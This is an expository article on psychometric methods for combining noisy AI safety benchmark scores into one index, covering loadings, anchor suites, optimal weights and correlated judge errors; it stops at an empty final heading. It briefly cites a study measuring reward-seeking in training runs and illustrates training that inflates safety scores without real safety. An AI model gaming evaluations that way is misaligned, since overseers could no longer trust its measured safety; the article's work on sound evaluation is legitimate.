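# Combining noisy AI safety evaluations into one index: how to weight and scale them, and when results can be compared across studies

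## Safety evaluations as noisy measures of a hidden property

An AI safety index is a weighted sum of a model's scores on several safety evaluations. Developers use such indexes to judge whether a change in training has made a language model safer, and outside evaluators use them to compare models from different companies. The sum is easy to compute, but the scores are hard to combine well because each evaluation is an imperfect measure with its own scale, and nobody can directly observe the property behind the scores. Psychologists and political scientists have long had the same problem with aptitude tests and attitude surveys, and they developed most of the statistics for dealing with it.

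### From prompts to a score

A suite is one evaluation, including its prompts, scoring rule and judge, and it gives each tested model one score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator sends potentially harmful requests to the tested model, and a second language model, the judge, labels each response harmful or not harmful. The headline result is the share of responses labeled harmful.

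SORRY-Bench, a typical case, has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk, from insults to financial crime to unqualified medical advice. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran them all in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. A small language model, which SORRY-Bench's developers had trained on 2,640 hand-labelled pairs of prompt and response, judged whether each response gave substantial help with the request. A model's score was the percentage of requests it was judged to have fulfilled. In the developers' own tests, the judge's agreement with human annotators was 81% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, so some of the labels are wrong.

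Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Some benchmarks count harmful responses and others count safe ones, so from here on, a higher score means a safer model unless we call it a harmful rate.

Evaluators then combine the results of several tests into one score. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, runs five datasets and reports one normalised mean per model. According to Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, people commonly read this mean as a measurement of model safety. Evaluators combine results partly for convenience and partly because averaging reduces noise, as Kuzushima explains for survey experiments in *10 Things to Know About Indices*. If two indicators each equal the true value plus independent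 noise with variance σ², their average equals the true value plus noise with variance σ²/2. With less noise, an experiment of the same size can detect a smaller effect, and a researcher with one outcome instead of five has less need to correct for testing many things at once. However, as Stewart and colleagues point out, two models with the same total can differ sharply on one particular behaviour, and the index hides this.

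When someone uses a score on the 440 prompts to certify a system as safe, they treat it as a measure of a hidden property of the system, which psychometricians call a construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, focuses on this inference from score to property. Official guidance asks evaluators to define the construct before testing. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government bodies, adds that they should identify any sub-components and measure them separately. However, that guidance deals mostly with capability tests and doesn't cover evaluations of how a model tends to behave or the interpretation of results.

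### The measurement model

The latent property, written η, is the safety property that the suites should reflect. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, give a simple model of how such a property turns into observed scores. For one model on one suite, with an intercept included, it reads:

score = α + λη + ε

The intercept α is the average score of a model whose η is zero. The loading λ is how many points the suite's score changes when η increases by one unit. If λ is zero, the suite gives no information about the property. The error ε includes everything else that affects the score. It averages zero and has variance σ², called the error variance.

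Models also differ in the property itself. The variance of η among the models tested is the latent spread, written ψ. If the error is unrelated to η, the two sources of variation add up, so that the variance of the scores is λ²ψ + σ². Reliability is the share of this that comes from the latent property:

reliability = λ²ψ / (λ²ψ + σ²)

Reliability depends on both the suite and the set of models tested, because the formula includes ψ, the latent spread among those models. A suite with λ = 1 and σ² = 0.5 has a reliability of 0.67 when ψ = 1, but only 0.5 among more similar models with ψ = 0.5.

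The last quantity is the latent effect τ, the average change in η that an intervention causes. For AI models the intervention might be new training data, a different training objective or an extra round of fine-tuning. In a comparison of models with and without it, the intercept cancels, the error averages out, and the expected difference in scores is λτ. This result needs some assumptions:

- The developer assigns the intervention at random, so that the two groups do not differ in η beforehand.
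- The intervention changes a suite's score only by changing the latent property (the exclusion assumption).
- Treating one model does not affect another, which would fail if, say, the untreated models learned from the outputs of the treated ones.

Random assignment is fairly easy for a developer who controls the training runs, but the exclusion assumption is harder to satisfy. For example, if the training teaches a model to open every answer with an apology, and the judge mistakes apologies for refusals, the score goes up without the model becoming any safer.

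The model also assumes that the score is linear in η. This cannot be right for a single pass/fail item, but it is more plausible for a sum of many. Fu and Green simulated sums of 5, 10, 15 and 20 pass/fail items and found that the relation between the sum and the latent variable became steadily closer to linear. It does so more slowly when errors are strongly correlated across items. The score on a suite of hundreds of varied prompts is therefore probably close to linear in η over most of its range, but not near the ceiling. Scores near the ceiling are common. In three of the HELM Safety datasets, Stewart and colleagues found that models passed 92 to 94% of the items on average, and hardly any model failed more than a few. Such a dataset may still separate weaker models, but it does little to distinguish the ones in the pool.

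A further assumption is that a single η underlies all the suites in the index. This is doubtful for safety, because in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) one factor explains only 47% of the variance in model abilities across eight safety benchmarks.

### Where the error comes from

One source of noise is the choice of prompts, since any suite contains only a few hundred of the countless prompts its makers could have written. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance across the wider set of similar questions. The choice of prompts adds error only to estimates of the latter, which seems the right target for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about safety in general.

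Prompts also come in clusters, so a suite carries less information than its prompt count suggests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, with ten in each risk category. Assuming ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the suite carries as much information as about 232 independent prompts. Clustering affects comparisons between models less than it affects absolute scores. If every model answers the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores, and the part of that effect the models share cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

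Results also vary because language models normally choose their words partly by chance, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Fraser and colleagues ran the same models through the same suite five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the results varied enough that chance in a single run could have changed a researcher's interpretation.

The judge looks like the largest source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and broke down the variance of the average rating. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, disagreement between judges over particular responses for 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions for 12.4%. Differences between the rated items within a hazard category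 accounted for 20.8%, and rerunning the same judge on the same responses for less than 0.5%. Conventional standard errors leave out most of this variance. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, they were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Collecting more prompts does not correct for a judge that is too lenient.

Zhang kept the judge model fixed and varied only its instructions, using twelve versions with the same definition of harm. For one tested model, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang had no human labels for these responses and so could not tell which version was closest to the truth. Messing found that the wording of the instructions had almost no effect on average, but both results can be right. Messing's average covered several judges, so the effects of wordings that make one judge stricter and another more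 lenient could cancel out. Most of Messing's items were also plainly safe, so a change in wording was unlikely to change how they were judged.

Not all of this belongs in ε. If one strict judge scores every model in a study, the strictness lowers all the scores and goes into the intercept, which cancels when the study compares treated with untreated models. But the loading may change too. Two of Zhang's versions shared a structure and an expert persona and differed only in surface wording, yet between them DeepSeek V3's harmful rate went from 13.3% to 33.3% and GPT-4.1's from 3.2% to 5.2%. Because the two increases are so unequal, the scale looks more stretched than shifted.

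*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety also depended on whether the tested model answered in multiple-choice or open-ended form. Two suites that use the same judge or format tend to have the same errors, so averaging them leaves more noise than the σ²/2 calculated for independent errors.

### What counts as one observation

What counts as error depends on what each row of the data represents. So far each row has been a model, but it could also be a training run (one execution of a training procedure with its own random seed) or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through a run).

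Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained for four passes through the data fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the run is the unit, real differences between seeds are differences in η and belong to the latent spread ψ, while randomness in the responses belongs to σ². Separating the two requires evaluating each run more than once. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) scores five training runs on roughly 200 to 245 responses each, and the spread across those runs also contains both training noise and evaluation noise.

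The training run is usually the natural unit for estimating a training method's effect, because it is what a developer can assign at random. Testing one treated model on ten thousand prompts gives a very precise score for that model but hardly any information about how the method would perform in another run. Five checkpoints from one run are also not five independent observations.

A cohort is a set of models used to estimate quantities such as ψ or to standardise scores. Cohorts are almost never random samples. Of the 81 models in the HELM Safety pool that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 21 come from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one developer often share training data, methods and ancestors. Related models also tend to fail on the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between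 the item-by-item results of variants in one fine-tuned family. For the overall score that a leaderboard would rank by, the correlation was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the tests, so the estimated dependence between related models varies with the resampling method. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 vision-language models had the statistical power of fewer than about three independent ones.

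Both results come from capability tests, and agreement on individual questions is not the same as similarity in a latent safety property. Still, developers reuse safety training across their own models, so this training is unlikely to make those models more independent of each other. An estimate of ψ from 81 models is therefore probably less certain than it would be if the models were independent, and it describes only those 81 models.

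### A constructed example

The running example from here on uses invented numbers. A developer tests a safety training method on three suites, A, B and C. The latent spread is ψ = 1 among runs that receive the method and also among runs that do not, and the method's latent effect is τ = 0.5. All three suites measure the same η, their errors are independent, and the exclusion assumption holds.

| Suite | Loading λ | Error variance σ² | Reliability | Raw effect λτ |
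|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The raw effects are the averages the developer would find over many experiments. With 20 runs in each group, the estimate from suite A alone would have a standard error of about 0.39, so a single experiment could easily give an estimate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

The change in the models is the same in all three suites, and the effects in the last column differ only because the suites convert that change into points at different rates. A reader who saw only that column might conclude that the method works four times as well on the behaviour in suite B as on the behaviour in suite C. The plain average of the three effects is about 0.58. If suite B's makers had multiplied all their scores by ten, the average would be about 3.58, even though the models would be no safer.

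Before reporting one number, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each suite, given that B tracks the property closely and C barely does. The developer also has to choose a unit for the result, such as points on one of the suites or standard deviations of the observed scores.

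## Choosing the unit in which the hidden property is measured

The running example gives suite A a loading of 1, but the scores don't determine that number. If we double every model's η and halve every loading, the product λη stays the same for every model and suite. The predicted scores therefore stay the same too, and no further testing could show which version is right. But the latent effect τ changes from 0.5 to 1.0, so a claim that a method "raises safety by 0.5" has no meaning until we fix the unit.

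### An anchor suite or a fixed variance

One solution is to pick a suite and set its loading to 1, which makes it the anchor suite and expresses η in its points. Fu and Green compare this to measuring a distance with two instruments, one marked in kilometres and the other in miles. Setting the first instrument's loading to 1 puts every effect in kilometres. In the running example, the choice of anchor changes the numbers as follows:

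| Anchor suite | Loading of A | Loading of B | Loading of C | Latent spread ψ | Latent effect τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The other solution is to set the latent spread ψ to 1, which makes the unit one standard deviation of the property among the tested models. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2026) dates the idea of an anchor to the 1960s and 1970s, but reports that most researchers now fix the variance instead.

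The drawback of fixing the variance is that the unit then depends on the cohort. In the running example, the unit is the same as when suite A is the anchor, because ψ is already 1. But if a second developer applies the same method to training runs that are more alike, with a ψ of 0.25 in suite A's units, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the same improvement of 0.5 points becomes an effect of 1.0. With suite A as the anchor, both developers would report 0.5. Many studies divide by the standard deviation of the observed scores, which makes the unit depend on the error variance as well.

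The choice of anchor can change some results, although researchers often call such choices normalisations and treat them as harmless. In *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, Freyberger (2021) calls a restriction a normalisation with respect to a quantity if imposing it doesn't change which values of that quantity fit the data. By this test, the choice of anchor is harmless for each suite's reliability, for whether τ is zero, and for the ratio between two methods' effects in one study. It isn't harmless for τ itself, as the last column of the table shows. The problem can be worse in more elaborate models. Freyberger found that in one popular type of model of how children's skills develop, measuring a skill in months instead of years could change the estimated effect of parents' investments. The model's equation for skill growth already determined the scale, so fixing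 it a second time distorted the other estimates.

### What the experiment has to satisfy

Once the anchor's loading is 1, the other loadings have to come from data. Fu and Green prove that an experiment can supply them under five assumptions, in addition to the linear model:

- Every suite is a valid measure, which here means only that its loading is not zero. A suite that all the tested models pass completely fails this condition, and so does one whose judge labels responses at random.
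- Chance decides which units receive the intervention. Comparing released models that used a method with released models that did not is no substitute, because companies that adopt the method may also do more safety work of other kinds.
- The exclusion assumption holds, so the intervention is unrelated to the errors on every suite.
- The errors are unrelated to the property itself. This fails if a judge often mistakes the long, careful refusals of the safest models for help, since the errors then become more negative as η rises. A ceiling does the same, because the safest models cannot score as high as a straight line would predict.
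- Treating one run does not affect another, and all treated runs receive the same intervention. If a developer revises the safety data halfway through the series, τ mixes the effects of two methods.

The fourth assumption never strictly holds for percentages. Fu and Green require the errors to be fully independent of η, but the chance variation in a pass rate shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 100%, so the size of the error depends on η. However, finding the loadings only requires the errors to be uncorrelated with η.

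### Two ways to find a loading

Take suite A as the anchor, and measure every score from its average so that the intercepts drop out. Then A's score is η + ε_A, which means that η equals A's score minus ε_A. Substituting this into the equation for suite B gives:

score_B = λ_B · score_A + (ε_B − λ_B ε_A)

Regressing B on A gives a slope flatter than λ_B, because A's score contains ε_A and so does the bracket, with the opposite sign. Part of the variation in A is therefore noise that B does not follow. The regression slope is λ_Bψ / (ψ + σ²_A), the true loading times the reliability of A. Among the untreated runs of the example, that is 2 × 0.67, or 1.33, and testing more runs would not bring it any closer to 2. A developer who used 1.33 would convert the effect of 1.0 on suite B into 0.75 points of suite A, when the true figure is 0.5.

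The remedy is an instrumental variable, which is correlated with A's score but not with anything in the bracket. Taking the covariance of both sides with the instrument removes the bracket, so λ_B is the instrument's covariance with B's score divided by its covariance with A's.

The intervention can serve as the instrument. Because it was assigned by lot and satisfies the exclusion assumption, it is unrelated to both errors. Its covariance with a score is its effect on that score times the variance of the assignment, and the variance cancels:

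λ_B = effect on B / effect on A = 1.0 / 0.5 = 2

A third suite, C, can also give this ratio, because it depends on η too. In the example, the covariance of C with B is λ_Cλ_Bψ = 1.0 and its covariance with A is λ_Cψ = 0.5, so the ratio is again 2. This method needs no intervention, only models that differ in η. But it requires C's errors to be uncorrelated with those of A and B, which is often not the case when suites share a judge or response format. The errors of A and B may be correlated with each other, because the formula does not use the covariance of A and B. So if two of the three suites must share a judge, they should be A and B.

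Fu and Green add that anything measured before the intervention can also be an instrument if it predicts η and is unrelated to the errors. If the intervention is a fine-tuning method, the instrument could be the base model's score on a separate suite with its own judge.

### Why the effect ratio needs a large effect

The effect ratio is unreliable when the intervention has little effect. If τ is zero, both effects are zero on average, and the ratio of their estimates is just noise divided by noise. This is a problem for safety research, where the question is often whether a method works at all.

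Fu and Green consider the uncertainty in estimated loadings small in practice. For n units split evenly between two groups, they approximate the variance of the effect ratio as (4/n)(σ²_B + λ²_Bσ²_A). This formula is right only when the effect, τ, is one unit. For other effects it must also be divided by τ², so halving the effect doubles the standard error. Their application had 1,578 survey respondents, and few developers can afford that many training runs. With the example's 40 runs and τ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.98 for a loading of 2. Even that is optimistic, because the approximation is poor when the denominator, the estimated effect on suite A, can change sign, and about one such experiment in ten would find a negative effect.

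The covariance ratio gives a more precise estimate here. With C as the instrument, its standard error from the same 40 runs is about 0.4, even though C is the least reliable of the three suites. Differences between runs give more information about the loadings than a modest intervention does.

Another limitation of the effect ratio is that suite B adds nothing to the estimate of τ if the developer uses the ratio alone to find λ_B. Dividing the effect on B by λ_B to put it in suite A's units then always gives the estimated effect on A. Extra suites make the estimate of τ more precise only if some information about their loadings comes from elsewhere, such as covariances between suites, earlier measurements, a different intervention or previous studies. Estimating τ from the anchor alone requires no loading, because the raw effect on suite A is already in the right unit.

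### When the two estimates disagree

An experiment with three suites provides more information than is needed to estimate the model, which statisticians call overidentification. Fu and Green count ten variances and covariances among the intervention and the three scores, but only eight unknowns. The covariances between the suites determine the loadings, and a single number, τ, must then account for all three effects, which leaves two conditions that the data can violate.

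VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, prove the general version of this condition. If a treatment changes the scores only through one latent variable, its effects on any two scores must be proportional to their loadings. For example, a treatment that changes one score but not another rules the model out, even if a single factor explains the correlations between the scores well. The same condition applies to any other variable related to the scores only through the latent one. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested it on a life-satisfaction questionnaire, using later deaths as the other variable, and found strong evidence against a single latent variable of this kind.

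If the covariance ratio and the effect ratio differ, some assumption is wrong, but the developer can't tell from the difference which one. In the running example, if suites B and C share a judge and their errors have a covariance of 0.2, the covariance ratio for B rises to 2.4 while the effect ratio stays at 2. If the errors are independent but the method adds 0.3 points to suite B without making the models safer, the effect ratio is 2.6, and the covariance ratio, calculated within each group, is still 2. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that a rejection is also compatible with several latent variables, or with none.

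More suites can help narrow down where the problem lies. *A unified model-implied instrumental variable approach for structural equation modeling with mixed variables* (Jin, Yang-Wallentin and Bollen, 2021) estimates and tests each suite's equation separately. Methods that fit all the equations at once can spread bias from one faulty equation to the others, so one bad suite may distort the loadings of good ones.

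Agreement between ratios is weak evidence of a single hidden property when the effects are estimated imprecisely. Fu and Green reanalysed an experiment in which canvassers talked with voters about undocumented immigrants, and two sets of questions measured the voters' attitudes and policy views. With each outcome measured on its own scale, the full conversation changed policy views 1.66 times as much as attitudes, and a shorter version 1.58 times as much. These ratios are close, as expected if both conversations work through one latent attitude, and a formal test found no conflict (p > 0.9). But the standard errors of the four effects were more than half as large as the effects, so the test could have missed a sizeable violation. A developer with 40 training runs has the same problem, because a gap between ratios of 2 and 2.6 could easily arise by chance.

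Even unlimited data would not reveal one kind of failure. If a method made models look safer on every suite in proportion to that suite's loading, the effect ratio and the covariance ratio would still agree, but the estimate of τ would be too high.

### Choosing an anchor and keeping it

Fu and Green call the choice of anchor arbitrary and report that it does not affect the statistical significance of the estimated effect. Jin and colleagues advise choosing the anchor carefully, and recommend a measure that depends on only one latent variable, which should explain a large share of the measure's variance. Whether the choice matters statistically depends on how the loadings are estimated. When a developer fits the whole model at once by maximum likelihood, changing the anchor changes only the units of the solution. When the developer estimates each loading with an instrument, the anchor's error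 enters every equation, so the choice affects how precise the loadings are. Jin and colleagues' advice is safer to follow because a noisy anchor also makes the unit hard to interpret.

A shared anchor can keep two studies comparable even if all their other suites differ. In the 2026 paper, Fu and Green simulated pairs of studies with 800 units each and a true latent effect of about 0.80 in both. The studies shared one measure and differed in two, which were nonlinear functions of the latent variable. Two standard ways of building an index without an anchor, principal components and inverse-covariance weights, produced average gaps of 0.26 and 0.37 between the studies' estimates. Linear anchor scaling reduced the gap to 0.07, and a version that allows curved relationships reduced it to 0.004. Fu and Green still recommend starting with the linear method because the flexible one is less stable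 and needs larger samples. The simulated anchor was also correct on average and worked identically in both studies, which is much harder to guarantee for a safety suite.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses an anchor to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, though the scale measures capability, not safety. Its model is an S-shaped curve with a slope and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it needs both a fixed unit and a fixed zero point. The researchers set the slope of WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. They also penalised large parameter values, which depend on the unit, so the choice of WinoGrande may have slightly affected more than the unit.

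Ho and colleagues expect that models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 would get nearly everything on WinoGrande right. The scale still works for newer models because harder benchmarks connect them to the older ones, but its unit no longer means much to a reader. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what GPT-5's score of about 2.6 means. They suggest expressing differences as multiples of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or converting scores into the length of task a model can complete.

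Safety suites can become too easy in the same way, and their owners may retire them. If suite A is retired, the developer can make B the anchor by multiplying every earlier effect by λ_B. If λ_B is 2, for example, 0.5 points on A becomes 1.0 on B. This requires an estimate of λ_B from a time when both suites were in use, or a link through other suites. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.4, all the converted effects share an uncertainty of about 20%, and averaging many of them does not reduce it.

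A revised anchor is more dangerous than a retired one, because its name stays the same and the change is easy to miss. Suppose the owners of suite A replace its judge, and a one-unit change in η now moves the score by only 0.8 points. The next study again sets A's loading to 1 and reports a latent effect of 0.4 instead of 0.5, as if the method had become a fifth less effective. The loadings of B and C reveal the change, since both rise by a quarter, to 2.5 and 0.625, but a developer who reports only the index would not notice. It makes sense to freeze the anchor's prompts, scoring rule and judge, including the judge's exact version and instructions, and to publish the other suites' loadings with every result.

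## The weights that minimise error when all suites measure the same thing

Once a developer knows the loadings, they can use each suite to estimate the latent property in the anchor's unit. Some estimates are much noisier than others, so a plain average wastes information. We assume for now that all the suites measure one property and that the developer knows each loading and error variance exactly.

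### Deriving the weights

Fu and Green first divide each score by its loading. Suite B's score, measured from its average, is 2η + ε_B, so half of it is η + ε_B/2. Every rescaled score is η plus noise, in suite A's points. Dividing an error by λ divides its variance by λ², so the error variance becomes σ²/λ². Suites A and C have the same error variance on their own scales, but in suite A's points C's is four times as large, because C responds half as strongly to η as A does.

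The index is a weighted average of the rescaled scores, with weights that sum to one. This constraint preserves the unit: if η rises by one point, so does the index, on average. If the errors are independent, the index's error variance in the running example is:

0.5w_A² + 0.1w_B² + 2w_C²

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one suite to another can't reduce this sum. That requires each suite's weight times its rescaled error variance to be the same for all suites. The best weights are therefore inversely proportional to σ²/λ²:

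w_j = (λ_j²/σ_j²) / (sum of λ²/σ² over all suites)

The error variance of the resulting index is one divided by that same sum.

| Suite | Rescaled error variance σ²/λ² | λ²/σ² | Weight | Multiplier for the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The third column adds up to 12.5, so the index has an error variance of 1/12.5, or 0.08, compared with 0.50 for suite A alone. The last column gives the weight divided by the loading, for use with raw scores. This division is easy to forget, and one formula in Fu and Green's supplement omits it. Applying the undivided weights of 0.16, 0.80 and 0.04 to the raw effects would give 0.89 instead of the true 0.5.

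If suite B's makers multiply all their scores by ten, λ² and σ² both rise a hundredfold and the weight stays at 0.80. The latent spread ψ doesn't appear in the formula, so the weights, unlike the reliabilities, don't depend on how alike the tested models are. Within one cohort, the weights are proportional to reliability / (1 − reliability), which rises steeply near 1, so B, with a reliability of 0.91, gets five times the weight of A, whose reliability is 0.67.

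Fu and Green compared methods in a simulation with three measures with very different noise levels. This index and a model fitted to all the data at once detected effects most often, and a plain average detected them least often. However, the weights depend only on noise, not on whether a suite is valid. If the method adds 0.3 points to suite B without making the models safer, the index puts the effect at 0.62 instead of 0.5, while suite A alone would still give the right answer. Anyone who puts 80% of an index's weight on one suite needs good evidence that the exclusion assumption holds for that suite.

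### What the index saves in training runs

The runs in each group also differ in η itself. With ψ = 1, the total variance is 1.50 for suite A and 1.08 for the index. The index therefore cuts the error variance by 84% but the total variance by only 28%. With 20 runs per group, using the index instead of suite A reduces the standard error of the estimated effect from 0.39 to 0.33.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about 94 runs per group with suite A, 69 with suite B and 68 with the index. Adding A and C to B therefore saves only about one run per group. A perfect measure of η would still require 63, because the spread in η would remain.

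A paired comparison lowers this floor. The developer makes two copies of a checkpoint, applies the method to one chosen at random and continues ordinary training on the other. Most of what makes runs differ is the same in both copies and cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. If the remaining difference in η has a variance of 0.1 across pairs, adding the errors of both copies brings the variance of the score difference to 1.1 for suite A and 0.26 for the index. With 20 pairs, which require the same number of tested models as before, the standard errors are 0.23 and 0.11. Suite A alone would now need more than four times as many pairs as the index to be equally precise, so good weights matter far more in this design. The pairs should start from different checkpoints, because otherwise the result will describe the method's effect on only one checkpoint.

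A leaderboard aims instead to estimate where each model stands. Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2012), in *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, judge an extra measure by how much it raises the correlation between the composite and its target. In the running example, the correlation with η is 0.82 for suite A, 0.961 for A and B together, and 0.962 for all three.

Their best estimate for an individual also pulls each score towards the average to allow for noise. Here it would multiply each model's distance from the average by 0.93. This reduces the typical error for single models but would also shrink the method's estimated effect from 0.5 to 0.46, so the weights used to estimate effects should sum to one.

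### When the errors are correlated

If suites share errors, the best weights depend on covariances too. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the rescaled errors and **1** a column of ones. Then:

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

Each suite's weight is proportional to the sum of its row in the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹, and the index's error variance is 1/(**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**). Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, traces weights of this form to a 1984 theorem by O'Brien. The theorem shows that, given several unbiased estimates of the same number, these weights produce the most precise unbiased weighted sum.

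Fu and Green's footnote on correlated errors has Σ as the last factor where it should have Σ⁻¹. In the running example, the misprinted version would give the noisy suite C twenty times the weight of suite B, and the weights would sum to only 0.21. Σ must also be computed for the rescaled errors, so the covariance between two raw errors has to be divided by the product of the two suites' loadings.

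To see what a shared judge costs, take two suites with a rescaled error variance of 0.5 each. If their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of 0.25. If the judge gives the errors a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 0.5 × (1 + 0.6)/2, or 0.40. The second suite then removes 0.10 of error variance instead of 0.25. For J such suites with correlation ρ and error variance v, the average has an error variance of:

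v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

As J grows, this approaches vρ, which is 0.30 here. Two suites with independent errors would therefore give a smaller error than any number of suites that share this judge. As with clustered prompts, J correlated suites are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is 1.25 for the two in this example.

Several judges help only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 items in a test of logical inference, and counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM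 Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones on three such tests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used ten judges that compared pairs of responses, the correlation was lower, at 0.206, and the judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

The weighting methods Kohli tried on a panel of judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have reached. Changing a panel's members was more useful. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, which raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56% and slightly raised its accuracy. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated the others. A developer choosing suites for an index could likewise prefer a mediocre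 suite whose errors differ from those of the other suites to a good one that repeats them.

These numbers can't be applied directly to suites, because the studies compared judges on the same items. A suite averages over hundreds of prompts, which partly cancels mistakes about single responses but doesn't remove a consistent tendency to misread some models' style. The correlation between two suites' errors could be lower or higher than that between two judges' labels.

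### Negative weights

The general formula can produce negative weights. Suppose suites B and C share a judge and their errors have a covariance of 0.2, as in an earlier variant of the example. The best weights are then 0.16 for A, 0.89 for B and −0.05 for C. Suite C's score is mostly noise, and some of that noise also affects B's score, so subtracting a little of C's score removes part of B's error.

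For two measurements, *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) shows that the noisier one gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. For B and C, the correlation is 0.45 and the ratio is 0.22.

Beyond this point, a higher assumed correlation makes the index look more precise. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, therefore warn physicists that assuming full correlation is not cautious. In the running example, if the developer assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the errors of B and C, the weights become 0.06, 1.17 and −0.22, and the calculated error variance is only 0.028. If the errors are actually independent, the true error variance with these weights is 0.235, about three times what the simpler formula would give.

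Lau avoids negative weights by minimising the variance while requiring every weight to be zero or more. With the covariance of 0.2, suite C gets a weight of zero, A gets 0.17 and B gets 0.83. The error variance rises only slightly, from 0.079 to 0.083. The index is also easier to defend, because with a negative weight on C, a model that did better on C and equally well on the other suites would get a lower safety score.

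### The value of another suite

Suppose J suites are equally good and have independent errors. Their index has an error variance of v/J, and one more suite lowers it by:

v/J − v/(J + 1) = v / (J(J + 1))

If v is 0.5, the second suite reduces the error variance by 0.25, the third by 0.083 and the fourth by 0.042. Fu and Green conclude that three or four equally reliable measures are usually enough for precision. If the suites' errors have correlation ρ, each of these reductions is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

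When suites differ in quality, the benefit of a new one depends on how much it raises the sum of λ²/σ². In the running example, another suite as good as B would raise the sum from 12.5 to 22.5 and lower the error variance from 0.08 to 0.044. Another suite like C would lower the variance from 0.08 to only 0.077. With the best weights and known loadings, an extra suite never makes the index noisier, however poor it is, but a poor suite can make a plain average noisier.

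Fu and Green also ask when money is better spent on measures than on respondents. In their example, researchers running a survey experiment with 500 respondents and one outcome measure have another $5,000 to spend. A new measure costs $1,000 and a new respondent $10. If the measures have a reliability of about 0.75, the best choice is to add one measure and 400 respondents. If the reliability is about 0.4, the best choice is to add two measures and 300 respondents, so lower reliability is a reason to buy more measures. Compared with spending the whole $5,000 on respondents, the best choice lowers the variance of the estimated effect by about 4% in the first case and 27% in the second.

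A training run usually costs an AI developer far more than evaluating it on one suite. If the run costs r times as much, and building a suite costs nothing, the best number of equally good suites with independent errors is about √(rv/ψ). With r = 100, v = 0.5 and ψ = 1, that is about seven suites, or about four if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Cheap evaluation therefore justifies more suites than a survey researcher would use, but only if the suites don't all make the same mistakes.

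Extra suites also allow more checks on the model's assumptions, and the developer can more easily spot a flawed suite if the estimated effect jumps whenever they leave it out. Adding valid suites can also dilute the bias from a flawed one. Fu and Green simulated a measure that the treatment affected directly, which violates the exclusion assumption, and the error in the estimated effect shrank as they added valid measures.

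### The canvassing experiment reanalysed

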